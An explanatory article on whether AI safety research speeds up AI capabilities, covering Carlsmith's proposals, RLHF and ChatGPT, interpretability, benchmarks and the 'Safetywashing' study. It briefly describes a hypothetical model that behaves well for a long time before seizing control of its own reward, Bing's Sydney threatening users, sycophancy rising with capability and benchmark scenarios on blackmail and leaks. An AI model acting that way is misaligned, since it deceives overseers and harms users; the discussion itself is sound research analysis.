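# Capabilities externalities of using AI for AI safety

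## The worry and the three main replies to it

A capabilities externality occurs when work meant to make artificial intelligence (AI) safer also makes it more capable in general or brings powerful AI sooner. Economists use "externality" for a harm or benefit to people outside a transaction. Here the harm, if there is any, falls on everyone who has to live with stronger AI before anyone knows how to control it.

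The subject matters more now because safety researchers increasingly plan to have AI do much of their work, such as running experiments on other models, forecasting new dangers, and finding software flaws for engineers to fix. A model that does these jobs well will probably be good at others, including the research that leads to stronger models. People in the field disagree about whether that overlap is large enough to count against the plan.

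### Basic terms

Frontier labs are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable models. Their main input is compute, meaning chips, data centres and the electricity to run them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model of the pace of AI development. The model divides a lab's compute between serving customers, capability research (training stronger models) and safety research (making models less likely to cause harm). At full speed, the modelled lab puts half of its compute into capability research and 5 percent into safety. Both figures are assumptions and do not come from any lab's accounts.

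Compute also provides AI labour, the cognitive work that AI models do in place of people. In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) argued for directing as much of this labour as possible towards keeping AI under control. He noted that models already label the neurons inside other models and screen other models' written reasoning for signs of cheating on a task.

Alignment research is research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. For example, researchers might test whether a model still follows its instructions when nothing in its input suggests that anyone is watching. Automated alignment research is alignment research done mostly by AI systems, which propose the ideas, run the experiments and interpret the results.

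AI R&D automation is the use of AI to do the research and engineering that produces more capable AI. For example, a model might write training code, launch fifty small training runs overnight and keep the settings with the best score. Given a different instruction, the same model could run an alignment experiment. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) therefore treats automation as something that could speed up both capability and safety research, and researchers have begun to measure how far it has gone.

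Timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. For AI that matches the best human scientists, 2028 would be a short timeline and 2050 a long one. A later arrival "gives society more time to prepare", as the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put it in Axios' *First look* (2026).

Time matters even more to people who want AI to do the safety work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if development goes twice as fast, labs replace each generation of models twice as quickly, so safety researchers have half as long to use it for alignment work. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, what safety researchers learn early also lowers the danger at every later level of capability, and they can keep learning while capability research pauses.

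A capabilities externality would arise if, for example, a safety group found a way to stop models from losing track of their instructions during long tasks. Users would get a model that stays within its limits, but the lab could also leave that model alone for longer, including on capability research. The standard real example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that safety researchers helped to develop and that made chatbots much more useful as products.

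### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith uses "AI for AI safety" to mean strategies that rely on future AI labour to make AI development safer. The case for them starts from the capability frontier, which is the most capable AI that a developer has built so far, and the safety range, which extends up to the most capable AI that the developer could handle safely. Once the frontier passes the edge of the range, the developer has built an AI that it can't handle safely.

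Two feedback loops move these lines, a framing Carlsmith recalls first hearing from the researcher Carl Shulman. In the AI capabilities loop, a lab uses its current models for capability research. They help build a better model, which then does better research, and the frontier moves again sooner than human researchers could have moved it alone. In the AI safety loop, people do safety research with models they can already use safely. The results extend the safety range, so people can safely use a more capable model, which can extend the range further.

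AI labour can strengthen the safety loop by improving safety techniques and the evaluation of risk, for instance through better forecasts and tests. It can also support capability restraint, which means deliberately slowing or stopping the development of more capable AI. Models might, for example, help rival states negotiate a limit and verify that the others keep it. So people can use the safety loop either to outpace the capabilities loop or to hold it back. But Carlsmith notes in a footnote that while the frontier stands still, the AI labour available to the safety loop also stops improving, and the loop's feedback stalls.

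Carlsmith most fears that only the capabilities loop will run. Large amounts of fast AI labour would then push the frontier forward while a few slow humans tried to extend the safety range, and without a great deal of restraint, the humans would run out of time. One reason to expect some imbalance is that safety is harder to measure than capability, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* notes, partly because it is difficult to tell whether a safety technique has worked on a system that hides its misbehaviour.

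Some people reject the plan because they think AI labour will stay unhelpful, unsafe or both until humans have made radical progress on alignment. According to Carlsmith, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, go further and want humans to enhance their own intelligence first. People who hold these views expect little safety benefit to offset a capabilities externality.

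Automating alignment research also doesn't have to mean giving up supervision of it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, a follow-up essay from April 2025, Carlsmith uses the term "hand-off" only for the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring that the work is safe and sound. Before that point, AI systems could do the research while people check the results and step in when they find a problem.

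In this picture, a capabilities externality occurs when work in the safety loop also feeds the capabilities loop, so that an effort to extend the safety range moves the capability frontier too. The picture makes this easy to overlook because it draws the range and the frontier separately. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made a closely related criticism in a comment on Carlsmith's essay. He wrote that separating the two would make sense if they were mostly independent or if most interventions moved only one of them, and he thought neither was true. Carlsmith conceded that they are not independent but kept the distinction, because risk grows with capability and the ability to make AI safe has to keep up. Both points seem right. The distinction is useful for saying what a safety project is for, but it doesn't show how far the project moves the capability frontier.

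### Where the idea came from

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) gave an early and influential statement of the underlying idea. Bostrom argued that bans on profitable technologies get broken, and that with something like a self-replicating nanobot, a single violation could be fatal. But people can influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom used the term "differential technological development" for holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For example, defences against nanobots should come before the nanobots spread, and vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors before biological weapons.

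Bostrom thought that a technology was generally neutral for security if it helped attackers and defenders equally. AI systems that find software vulnerabilities are a current example of a tool that helps both sides.

In 2002, Bostrom put superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies especially worth promoting. He argued that its dangers would have to be faced at some point anyway, and that having it early would help with other dangers, for instance by shortening the gap between dangerous nanotechnology and adequate defences. By this reasoning, which seems strange next to the present debate, bringing powerful AI sooner might have counted in a safety project's favour.

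Twenty years later, a group of machine learning researchers treated the same effect as a drawback. Their 2022 series of posts, *Pragmatic AI Safety*, proposed a way to expand safety research within ordinary machine learning and made "minimal capabilities externalities" one of its three pillars. They worried that expanding safety research would be unsafe if the research also advanced capabilities, so they asked researchers to "avoid advancing capabilities in the name of safety".

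In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, brought Bostrom's idea to a wider audience under the name d/acc. The "d" stands for several words, chiefly defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential, and "acc" stands for acceleration. Buterin wanted people to build technologies that help defence more than attack and that spread power instead of concentrating it. In a follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), he wrote that the objection to his first essay he had found most compelling came from the AI safety community. It was that speeding up the good technologies might be enough with half a century to spare, but with only a few years left, "we also have to slow down the bad". Buterin agreed enough to back legal liability for AI harms and, if that proved too weak, building the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical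 moment.

Two essays published on 14 March 2025 applied this line of thought to AI labour itself. In one, Carlsmith described his proposal as a close relative of d/acc with a narrower target, since Buterin was also concerned with pandemics and authoritarian government. The other, Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security*, by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, discussed differential acceleration, which means speeding up some AI abilities or uses relative to others so that protective ones arrive before the dangers they address. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt wanted to bring forward particular safety applications, such as forecasting tools, automated negotiation and systems for verifying treaties. They argued that a head start of a few months could matter if it reversed the order in which a danger and its remedy appear.

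Both essays addressed the externality worry only outside their main text. Carlsmith listed it in a footnote and promised to return to it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt discussed it in the first of Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), where they asked whether speeding up any AI application might shorten timelines and so lower the odds of getting through safely. They also observed that people differ widely on how seriously to take this worry, so no single answer was likely to satisfy every reader.

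### Carlsmith's three replies

Carlsmith kept the promise in April 2025, in the second appendix to *Can we safely automate alignment research?* The appendix briefly covers six practical concerns about AI for AI safety, including that people who want to build dangerous AI anyway could use the idea as an excuse, and that it could draw attention away from capability restraint. Under the heading "Capabilities externalities", Carlsmith raises the worry that such efforts "will further accelerate AI capabilities" and gives three replies.

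1. Efforts at AI for AI safety do not have to make any kind of AI labour available sooner. They can concentrate on making heavy use of that labour for safety once it exists.
2. It will often be worth speeding up applications that are especially relevant to safety, above all where they overlap little with capability research in general.
3. Safety-motivated people should not hold themselves back much for fear of externalities. The resources that already go directly into frontier capabilities are massive, so the extra push from safety efforts is probably small by comparison, and meaningful safety benefits can outweigh it fairly easily.

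When he wrote this, Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds AI safety work. Later that year, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he announced that he was moving to Anthropic, a frontier lab, to help design the character of its model, Claude.

### A safety team with four options

An invented example helps show how these replies differ. A small safety team has four project proposals and the budget for one. For each project, the team needs to know how much safer it would make the world and how much sooner it would bring dangerous AI. Both are counterfactual effects, measured against what would have happened without the project.

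- **(a) Buy model time for interpretability work.** Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a neural network. The team would pay for access to a model that is already on sale and have it label many thousands of neurons in another model, a job that would take people years. It would not train or improve any model.

- **(b) Build a forecasting tool.** The team would take an existing model, connect it to news and data sources, and tune it to estimate the chance of specified events, such as a serious AI-assisted cyberattack within the next year. Governments and labs could use the estimates to prepare.

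- **(c) Make a dataset that improves models' philosophical reasoning.** The team would hire philosophers to write and grade arguments, and labs could then train their models on the results. Its target is conceptual reasoning, which deals with questions that neither experiment nor formal proof can settle. Some alignment research depends on such reasoning, and models have not always been good at it: the author of *LLMs for Alignment Research* found an earlier version of Claude useful for programming but not for philosophy, and thought that a shortage of training data might be part of the explanation. That was a general impression, without systematic tests behind it.

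- **(d) Develop a general technique for AI agents.** Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision. The team would look for a better way for them to plan, remember what they have done and recover from mistakes, because its own alignment experiments keep failing halfway through. The technique would work just as well for an agent doing capability research.

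## How safety work speeds up AI in general

The invented team's option (d) would speed up AI in general because its technique is useful for both alignment experiments and capability research. Safety work can also speed it up less directly, through what researchers learn about models, the tests they build, and the money and people they attract. How much these effects matter depends on how soon someone else would have done the same work, and most of the disagreement is about that timing.

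### How RLHF became a product

RLHF is the best-documented case, and its main events ran from 2017 to early 2023. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. This makes it good at continuing text, but if someone asks it a question, it may continue with more questions. RLHF uses three steps to teach it to answer.

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate them.
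2. People rank several of the model's own answers to the same request. The developer uses the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will like. If it gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). A lead of one point means 73 percent.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for straying too far from the step 1 model discourages strange answers that only the reward model likes.

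In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano explained why he worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI. He thought the simplest plausible way to align a model was to have people rate its actions and train it towards those they rated highly. He expected basic versions to run into trouble because people can't always tell good actions from bad ones, and he had more ambitious versions in mind. But before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so he set out to show that the basic version worked.

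His colleague Geoffrey Irving started a larger team in 2018 to apply the method to language models. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team and refined the method until it seemed ready for products. Some team members then began putting it into production, and their work grew into a separate team.

In March 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF. About 40 contractors wrote and ranked answers for the training. Evaluators preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to GPT-3 about 85 percent of the time. On tasks that called for using only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with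 41 percent for GPT-3. The RLHF training of the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2 percent of the computing used to train GPT-3.

These were mostly gains in usefulness. GPT-3 already had many of the skills people wanted, and RLHF made them easier to use. RLHF also made the model slightly worse on several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, until the researchers mixed some ordinary next-word training back in. For a company that sells access to its models, a more usable model can be worth as much as a bigger one, and the revenue helps pay for the next model.

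OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in much the same way, on 30 November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

### How much sooner RLHF brought powerful AI

In his defence, Christiano argued that RLHF mattered less to products than people assumed, because imitating good answers (step 1 alone) "works nearly as well", and that others would have adopted RLHF anyway. In a footnote, he made what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 made him one of the hundred people who had most accelerated AI, though not one of the top ten. He guessed that this work had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

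Christiano also doubted that delay would have helped much. He thought that without RLHF, people would have underestimated language models for longer, then sped up more abruptly once they noticed what the models could do. Researchers call the gap between what models can do and what people get out of them an overhang. Christiano thought that avoiding an overhang made up for most of what was lost by moving faster, since he expected most effective safety work to happen on models close to the dangerous level.

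In a comment on Christiano's post, a critic whom Christiano calls Oliver thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's success amounted to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a good deal since GPT-3, and that ChatGPT caused a stir mainly because anyone could use it and few people had realised how good language models already were.

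Oliver and Christiano came closer once they agreed on what they were counting. Oliver meant an extra $10 billion, out of total AI investment that he put at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023. Christiano could accept an increase of 2 to 5 percent, and estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Oliver estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He expected the extra money to go more directly into general AI than most AI investment does, and saw some chance that the release had set off a much faster race. Since he credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, his figures imply that RLHF sped up powerful AI by at least four to eight weeks.

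Those figures leave out most of the argument about who else would have done the work. Christiano pointed to John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist whose team he thought had built ChatGPT. Oliver replied that Schulman also cared about safety, and that Anthropic, the only other lab he knew of with its own RLHF work, employed many of the same people. DeepMind had also used RLHF for a chatbot called Sparrow in September 2022, but Irving was one of its authors, so this was hardly an independent discovery. Google's FLAN is better evidence for Christiano's view. In 2021 its developers showed that training a model on written instructions and answers, without any RLHF, made it much better at unfamiliar tasks. So someone would probably have built an instruction-following assistant anyway, though perhaps not one that a company would have been willing to release.

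Oliver thought a natural experiment in early 2023 showed that the alternatives to RLHF were commercially useless. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, threatened and insulted users, and outside observers guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Others in the thread replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, since older models without RLHF didn't have some of Sydney's faults. One commenter suggested that RLHF might do little to improve a model's good answers but much more to prevent bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a model largely by how bad its worst answers are. If so, RLHF sped up ChatGPT's release because it made the model safer for the public to use.

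*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) argues against treating such gains as small, because progress builds on itself and a slight push early on can bring disaster much closer. A commenter pointed out that this doesn't follow if capability grows exponentially. For example, if capability doubles every year, a new technique that suddenly adds 2 percent gives the field what it would otherwise have gained in about ten days. Every later milestone then arrives about ten days sooner, no matter how early the technique came.

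Another commenter thought the argument might hold if growth were faster than exponential, as it could be once AI does much of the research. In a simple model of this kind, capability C grows at a rate proportional to C squared and becomes infinite at a definite date. A 2 percent gain then removes about 2 percent of the time left, which is ten weeks if the date is ten years away but only one week if it is a year away. In that model, early work such as RLHF shortens timelines far more than the same gain would today.

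Estimates of the speedup range from days to a few months, and all of them are guesses by people who knew the work well. A few weeks or so seems most reasonable. Christiano thought the strongest case against people like him was that safety-minded researchers had helped to train large language models. That was deliberate capability work, so the externality argument doesn't cover it.

Christiano argued that researchers can study how a model might turn on its overseers by giving a weak model a motive to do so, without searching for new capabilities. A commenter in the thread then imagined a safety experiment that uncovers a capability technique by accident. In the example, a researcher named Alice has a model that learns to seize control of its own reward, and she stops it by adding a penalty for getting close to doing so. Bob objects that future models will explore their surroundings and pick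 up dangerous knowledge without seeming to aim at anything, so they also reward the model for exploring. The model behaves well for a long time while steadily improving at its task, then takes over the reward. The experiment gives them a more realistic example of the danger, but it also shows that rewarding exploration makes a model more capable. The commenter granted that researchers already knew about such rewards, so this particular experiment would reveal little new about capabilities.

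### "Let's think step by step"

People who worry about externalities often cite a second case from 2022. Adding "Let's think step by step" to a question makes many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that this raised one GPT-3 model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 18 to 79 percent. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first well-known reasoning model, a type that developers train to write long chains of reasoning. People who cite this case argue that a harmless-looking way to draw out one skill led to a breakthrough in all skills.

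The timing fits the claim only loosely. Researchers at Google had shown in January 2022 that worked examples in a prompt could get models to reason in steps. In March, two months before Kojima's paper, Eric Zelikman and colleagues were training a model on its own written reasoning, keeping the attempts that ended in correct answers, which is much closer to how reasoning models work. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a fuller method in January 2025. It told a model to reason before answering and rewarded it for correct answers, and the model's score on a hard mathematics contest rose from 16 to 71 percent. The instruction resembles Kojima's prompt, but most of the gain came from the training.

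None of this began as safety work either. A better example of safety work that may have sped up AI in general is OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step*, from May 2023. Hunter Lightman and colleagues trained a reward model to judge each step of a solution, and argued that this was also good for alignment because it rewards reasoning that people approve of. Their best system solved 78 percent of a sample of competition problems. But DeepSeek listed rewarding individual steps among its failed attempts, so the method with the alignment rationale was not what made its model work.

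*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* uses the same history to argue for keeping quiet. Players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, had discovered step-by-step prompting well before the labs adopted it, and the post claims that this delay drastically slowed progress. A commenter asked for evidence. GPT-3 reached the game in mid-2020 and Google's paper appeared in January 2022, so silence could have delayed progress on this one technique by at most about a year and a half. The effect was probably smaller, because the models of 2020 gained less from the technique and nobody had yet turned it into a training method.

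The case shows that a method aimed at one kind of problem can spread to many others, which is relevant to the team's option (c), the philosophy dataset. It is only weak evidence that safety researchers caused the spread.

### Interpretability and the design of models

Interpretability could also speed up capability research, because a researcher who knows how a model does something can try to build the same ability into a cheaper model.

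The usual example is H3, a model design from December 2022. Earlier that year, Anthropic researchers had published a study of induction heads, small mechanisms inside language models that continue repeated patterns. If "Mr Dursley" has appeared in a text and "Mr" then appears again, an induction head makes "Dursley" a likely next word. The researchers studied transformers, the standard design, which compare each word with all the earlier ones. This takes a lot of computation in long texts. State space models, which keep a running summary of the text, need less, but at the time they were worse at language.

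Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues tested why state space models were worse than transformers at predicting text. They used two small artificial tasks, one based on induction heads and one on recalling which item had followed another, and found that existing state space models did badly. They then designed H3 to do well on both tasks. H3 nearly matched a transformer at predicting ordinary text, and a hybrid with two transformer-style layers did slightly better than the transformer.

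Safety research clearly led to a capability gain here, and its influence continued. In 2023, Dao and Albert Gu used an induction task again for Mamba, a better-known successor to H3. In October 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI tested a new layer on a related recall task before using it in Kimi Linear, which replaces three quarters of its compute-heavy layers with more efficient ones. But researchers had used recall tasks to test new designs since at least the mid-2010s. Anthropic's study gave the H3 team a better reason to think that such tasks mattered for language. Without it, they would have had to guess which of many small tests to rely on, and that might have delayed them by months.

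Another case from 2025 shows that this understanding can come from outside safety research. Language models often give a lot of attention to the first few words of a text, regardless of what they are. Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues described these "attention sinks" in 2023 while looking for an efficient way to run models on very long texts. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, have a built-in way to give attention to no word at all instead. Companies have their own reasons to study how their models work internally, so the effect of safety-motivated interpretability is smaller than a list of its uses would suggest.

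The team's option (a) would do little to speed up AI this way unless designers learned something about how to build models from its neuron labels. Publishing a mechanism with a simple test for it, as happened with induction heads, is more likely to help them.

### Safety tests as targets

Researchers need a test to find out whether a model has a dangerous skill. A developer who wants a model to have that skill can use the same test to choose between training methods, or create similar tasks for training.

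MLE-bench, a benchmark OpenAI published in October 2024, shows how safety work can speed up AI in general. It tests AI agents on 75 past machine learning competitions, and it was partly meant to give warning of models that could do AI research on their own. The best agent at launch won at least a bronze medal in 17 percent of the competitions. OpenAI released the code so that others could run the benchmark, and agent builders began to compete for higher scores. In June 2025 a group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University presented ML-Master, an agent for automating AI development, and cited its medal rate of 29 percent as the main evidence that it worked.

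The test gave these builders a common target, but the competitions were already public, and Stanford researchers had released a similar, smaller benchmark in 2023. A score also helps a developer less than a large set of training tasks would. The risk is greater when safety researchers build a skill test that nobody else would have made and publish the tasks with an automatic grader, because a developer can then use both for reinforcement learning. Keeping the tasks private avoids most of this risk but makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

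### Money, recruits and reputation

Safety work can also draw resources into AI even when it produces no technique. Beyond shorter timelines, Oliver worried most that ChatGPT had brought more companies into the race, with Google and Microsoft both committing more heavily. Another commenter saw a possible benefit, because large companies often favour rules that burden smaller rivals, and sudden breakthroughs make the public more willing to regulate.

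A reputation for safety helps a company recruit people for capabilities work as well as safety work. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching pretraining, the initial stage in which large models learn to predict the next word. According to the blogger Antonin, in *Good people refuse to do bad things* (2026), Coxon had joined Anthropic mainly because of its reputation for safety. If so, that reputation attracted someone who then worked on making models more capable. But Coxon might well have stayed at OpenAI otherwise, in which case the reputation only moved a capabilities researcher from one lab to another.

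Outside organisations can also add to the labs' appeal. In the comments on *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, a reader asked whether 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, gave the labs credibility by recommending jobs there. This is plausible, but hard to measure.

People and attention also move from capabilities work to safety, and each skilled engineer who switches leaves one fewer training models. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, has written that ChatGPT convinced him that AI was much further along than he had assumed, and that he decided to devote his life to reducing its risks. RLHF helped to make ChatGPT, so it also contributed to a leading researcher's move away from capability work. When Coxon left, his statement drew more than 115 million views, and Beatrice Nolan, in *Anthropic researcher resigns,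 warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026), reported that key staff still at the company publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe.

### Whether safety staff should leave

On 8 October 2026 Bengio published an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He accepted some real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he argued that safety efforts inside the companies don't slow the race enough, because they sometimes conflict with the aim of "making the next model easier to ship". He wanted people to join groups such as LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. LawZero had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany.

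Some people, including Joe Benton, had already made this move. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he announced that he was joining METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, because competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. His departure affects the externality differently from Coxon's. A company loses capability work directly when a pretraining researcher leaves, but the departure of a safety researcher removes safety work and affects capabilities only to the extent that this work made models easier to sell or to use in research.

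One argument for staying at an AI lab is that insiders could warn the public at a critical moment. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that this is unlikely to work for most insiders. Labs will probably restrict the key information to senior staff, a person can sound the alarm only once, and the warning signs would have to be clear.

The blogger Scott Alexander's post *Against SURA* made a broader case against quitting. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", and covers calls for companies and countries to stop as well as for employees to leave. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), Alexander would prefer a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. Much of the remaining hope then depends on companies that take alignment seriously reaching powerful AI first, and there would be less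 hope of that if the people who care most left them. Mowshowitz called the poor odds of a pause Alexander's strongest point, but disagreed about the effect of quitting. He thinks people who leave and say why do raise awareness, which can help even without a pause.

Vitalik Buterin, in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), objected that the fallback plan asks the careful companies to race as fast as they can, widen their lead, and pause at the last moment to work on safety. The plan speeds up capabilities on purpose, so it needs a much stronger defence than an accidental speed-up would. Alexander, quoted in Ben Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), replied that he would much rather have a mutual pause or an agreement among the careful companies, but accepted that they might fail to reach one. The plan also depends on the careful companies having a lead they can use for the pause.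 CA23's *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's lead is likely to be less than a month. CA23 grants that the company's commercial success gives it influence over policy and that it has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Irving, who had led OpenAI's early RLHF work on language models, proposed an option between racing and quitting. A company would stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments, and move the staff to alignment and product work. It would resume if its pause did not lead others to pause. This would take people off capability research while keeping them together, which partly answers Alexander's worry. But the staff who moved to products would earn the company money, which it could spend on a larger training run if the pause failed.

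## Measuring how far safety and general capability move together

Most estimates so far are guesses by people who were involved. Researchers can also measure the overlap between safety and capability by testing many existing models to see whether the more capable ones also score better on safety, or by training a single model on one skill and seeing what else changes.

### Scoring many models

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) examines whether the benchmarks that labs report as evidence of safety mostly measure general capability. If they do, a lab can train a bigger model and present its higher safety scores as progress on safety, which is the practice the title refers to.

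1. Score many models on ordinary capability benchmarks. The main analysis used 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning. Rescale the results so that every benchmark has the same average and spread.
2. Extract the main common factor. A technique called principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the benchmark results that varies most from model to model. Each model's weighted sum is its capabilities score. Among the chat models, this one number captured about 71 percent of the variation in all the results.
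3. Correlate the capabilities score with each safety benchmark, after arranging every benchmark so that higher means safer. Ren and colleagues used Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings. It is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they have no overall relation and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Here are five invented models' scores on two capability tests and two safety tests. Jailbreaks are prompts meant to get a model to break its rules.

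| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Capabilities score | Avoiding false claims | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | −2.0 | 30 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 40 | −0.5 | 45 | 80 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 0.5 | 50 | 40 |
| D | 70 | 30 | 0.0 | 55 | 60 |
| E | 80 | 60 | 2.0 | 70 | 70 |

The average score is 60 on the knowledge test and 40 on the maths test, with a standard deviation of 14.1 on both. Model A is 20 points below average on each, so its rescaled result is −1.41 on both. With only two tests that correlate positively, the main common factor weights each by 1/√2. A's capabilities score is therefore (−1.41 − 1.41)/√2, or −2.

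Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the gap between a model's two ranks. The capability order, from weakest to strongest, is A, B, D, C, E. The order for avoiding false claims is A, B, C, D, E, so the ranks of C and D each differ by one. The squared gaps add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For resisting jailbreaks, the squared gaps add up to 20, so the correlation is 1 − 120/120 = 0.

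With real models, Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. These are some of their figures for chat models, as decimals:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts correctly | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
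| MT-Bench | Gives answers that a grading model rates highly | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists jailbreaks that people have written | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

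For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, and Ren and colleagues counted anything below 0.4 as low. The biosecurity figure is unsurprising because the benchmark is a knowledge test with the scoring reversed. More capable models were better at recognising what is right, as measured by ETHICS, but they were also more sycophantic.

Two measures of the same property can differ greatly in how closely they track accuracy. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while another, the root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score also rewards correct answers, so ranking different models by it largely ranks them by accuracy. It works much better for comparing two calibration methods on a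 single model, where accuracy may hardly change.

Some of the high correlations are weaker evidence about safety research than they seem. *Safetywashing* counts GPQA, a set of hard science questions, as a benchmark for scalable oversight, which means supervising models on work that people can't easily check. GPQA scores had a correlation of 0.78 with capability. Its designers intended it for experiments on whether people can get reliable answers from a model that knows more than they do. A model's own score on the questions was bound to rise with capability, and it doesn't measure how well any supervision method works.

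### What later benchmarks found

The results also depend on what researchers count as safety. Ren and colleagues treated Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, as an alignment benchmark, and found that its scores had a correlation of 0.62 with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) instead used the Chatbot Arena ranking to measure capability, and found that it was only weakly related to how readily models turned to dangerous abilities. Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, turned to them less readily than most of the models ranked above it.

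*LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests computer-use agents on long tasks, found that models better at following instructions generally behaved more safely. The trend was clearest among proprietary models, but their developers had probably also given the stronger ones more safety training, so the trend doesn't isolate the effect of capability. The comparison also excluded runs where the agent failed to complete the task.

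The most careful follow-up shows that such correlations can depend heavily on how safety is scored. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The average of a model's accuracy on safe records and its accuracy on unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with MMLU, a broad knowledge test, but the share of safe records it labelled correctly correlated at only 0.16. R-Judge's headline score was an even worse measure of judgement, because a model that answered "unsafe" every time would beat five of the 21 models with valid results.

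Wang and colleagues also found an apparent trade-off between two of the safety benchmarks when they had tested seven models, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Five models, as in the invented example, are far too few to estimate a correlation reliably. Even the 26 models in *Safetywashing* provide fewer than 26 independent cases, because several belong to the same families.

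In Wang and colleagues' tests, models that knew more were better at customer-service tasks (0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). A single figure for how far "safety" moves with capability would not show this difference.

### Why a correlation doesn't show a side effect

Suppose the safety team trains model C to answer "I don't know" when it is unsure. C then makes fewer false claims, but it knows no more than before and is no better at maths. The correlation of 0.9 between avoiding false claims and capability did not reveal this possibility, because it arose from differences between the models unrelated to such training. For example, the developer of E may have used more computing power than the developer of A, which improved both.

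*Safetywashing* provides evidence for this common cause. Ren and colleagues found that safety scores had almost the same correlations with the amount of computing used in training (0.83 for TruthfulQA, for example) as with capability.

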